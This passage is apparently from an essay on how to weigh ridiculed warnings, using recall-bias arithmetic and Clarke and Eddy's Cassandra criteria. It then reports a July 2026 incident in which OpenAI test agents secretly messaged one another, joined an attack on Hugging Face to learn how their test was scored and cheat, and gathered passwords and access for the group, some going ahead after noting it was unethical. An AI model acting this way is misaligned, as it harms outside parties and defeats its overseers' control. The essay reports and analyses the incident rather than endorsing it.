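Judging these officials by hindsight would be as unfair as judging the commanders at Pearl Harbor that way. Hansen and Tickner think the decision may have been reasonable, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died. But one member of the advisory committee suggested a middle course, which was to make the vaccine and store it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Some of his colleagues thought it would then take too long to distribute, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. Experiments also suggested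 that the virus was mild, though one of them involved only six volunteers.

### Why remembered warnings mislead

People remember the ridiculed warnings that came true and retell them as lessons. They mostly forget the false ones, unless they were famous, expensive or funny. Suppose people ridicule 1,000 warnings, 10 of which are true, and later remember all 10 true ones but only 1% of the 990 false ones, which is about 10. About half of the warnings they remember would be true, although only 1% of those ridiculed were.

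The result depends heavily on how many false warnings people forget. If they remembered 10% of the false warnings, only about 9% of all the warnings they remembered would be true. If they remembered one in a thousand, the figure would be about 91%, even though the same warnings had been made. Someone who concludes from Pearl Harbor, the financial crisis and the ozone layer that mocked warnings are usually right may be judging only from the stories people like to tell.

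This can also work in the other direction. An economist who has spent years arguing with environmentalists may remember Ehrlich's failed predictions and forget the warnings about the ozone layer, which were right. The remedy in both cases is to record warnings when people make them and check all of them later, much as one would score judgements of absurdity.

In *Warnings* (2017), Richard A. Clarke and R. P. Eddy tried to explain how to recognise the warnings that deserve more attention. Clarke had been the White House's counter-terrorism chief and had warned about al-Qaeda before September 2001. He and Eddy studied cases in which people ignored an expert's correct warning of a disaster, including the flooding of New Orleans in 2005 and Bernard Madoff's fraud. They call these experts Cassandras, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed.

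Their criteria cover four subjects:

- The warning: the event has never happened before, sounds outlandish, or is too big to take in, but people could still do something about it.
- The decision-makers: nobody is clearly responsible, other business fills the agenda, or the problem is too technical for them.
- The person giving the warning: a proven technical expert who relies on data, questions accepted opinion, and feels anxious and personally responsible. Many of them are also hard to get on with.
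- The critics: they demand more certainty than anyone could have, have money or reputation at stake, or lack expertise in the subject.

The most useful of these are expertise and data. Many of the others help explain why people would ignore a true warning, but people would ignore a false one for the same reasons. For example, a prediction that aliens will land next week is outlandish, has no precedent and is nobody's responsibility.

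Clarke and Eddy also chose past Cassandras who had been right, so they couldn't count how many people with the same qualities had been wrong. Ehrlich had several of those qualities. He was a deeply worried scientist who used data, though he studied butterflies rather than farming. Suppose that 90% of people who give true warnings have the right qualities, and so do 30% of those who give false ones. A warning with a 1% chance of being true would then have about a 3% chance if it came from someone with those qualities. That may be enough to justify a closer look, which is mainly what Clarke and Eddy wanted from decision-makers. They applied their criteria to several people whose warnings had not yet been proved right or wrong, including Yudkowsky on AI.

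### The AI incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks by themselves, could exploit weaknesses in software. It had meant to keep the agents off the internet and separate from one another. It had also left out some of the safeguards it uses for its customers, to measure what the agents could do. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible.

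METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test would score their answers, so that they could cheat. OpenAI's technical report called these actions an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test. The actions didn't improve the agents' scores. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents expected a check on how they got their answers, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't include one.

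Some early coverage played the incident down. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. METR later examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. It found that some agents had recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined in anyway, while others refused.

OpenAI had clearly imagined that its agents might misbehave, since it tried to confine them. As at Pearl Harbor, the failure was in how people responded to the signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several. A team at OpenAI noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an earlier run of the same test, and those on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. The main attack on Hugging Face took place from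 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI didn't discover it until 20 July.

This contradicts some earlier reassurances. LeCun had said in 2023 that the machines would sit in a data centre with an off switch, and Schmidt had expected people to notice a problem and turn the computers off. OpenAI could stop the tests once it understood what was happening, but for more than a week nobody knew there was a reason to.

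The incident also weakens Thorstad's argument from GPT-4o, which had given sensible moral reasons for not harming people to cure cancer. These agents could also produce moral objections, and many went ahead anyway. The incident counts against the suggestion that only a domineering machine would seek power, too. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and begun collecting passwords and access that might help the group.

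Ng's position in 2015 is harder to assess. He had said that AI turning evil was hundreds or thousands of years away, and these agents weren't evil. But if his comparison with overpopulation on Mars meant that there would be no practical work to do on controlling AI for a very long time, it was proved wrong within about eleven years.

Other sceptics can find support in the same reports. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that ordinary safeguards would do much to control AI. OpenAI says that the version of the system its customers use can make an attack of this kind over 100 times less likely, and that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. These are the company's own estimates, and it improved its monitoring with hindsight, but the estimates suggest that better precautions would have helped a great deal. The incident also shows that a leading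 company didn't apply such precautions everywhere.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The incident does not establish a risk of extinction, because the agents broke into computers to cheat on a test, and nobody has shown that they had any further goal or could have kept going without OpenAI's machines. In Thorstad's terms, it is evidence that power is useful for many goals and that some agents will pursue it, but not that they will pursue enough to remove humanity from control. METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something much more harmful in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behaviour. METR also did not set out to answer the question about AI surviving on its own that had mattered most in the adversarial collaboration.

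The incident doesn't seem to have been a freak event. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. But the incident confirmed a warning, and people remember confirmed warnings. Fewer will recall that in February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. Many researchers mocked the decision. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

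How much the incident should change someone's mind depends on how surprising it was given their earlier view. Suppose a sceptic gave AI a 0.1% chance of ending humanity, and thought an incident like this had a 90% chance of happening by now if AI is that dangerous. If they thought it had a 45% chance even if AI isn't that dangerous, because companies are careless and software has flaws, the incident should only double their estimate, to 0.2%. If they had put that 45% at 5% instead, their estimate should rise to about 1.8%. Few people wrote down such figures before July, so anyone can now easily claim to have expected something like this.
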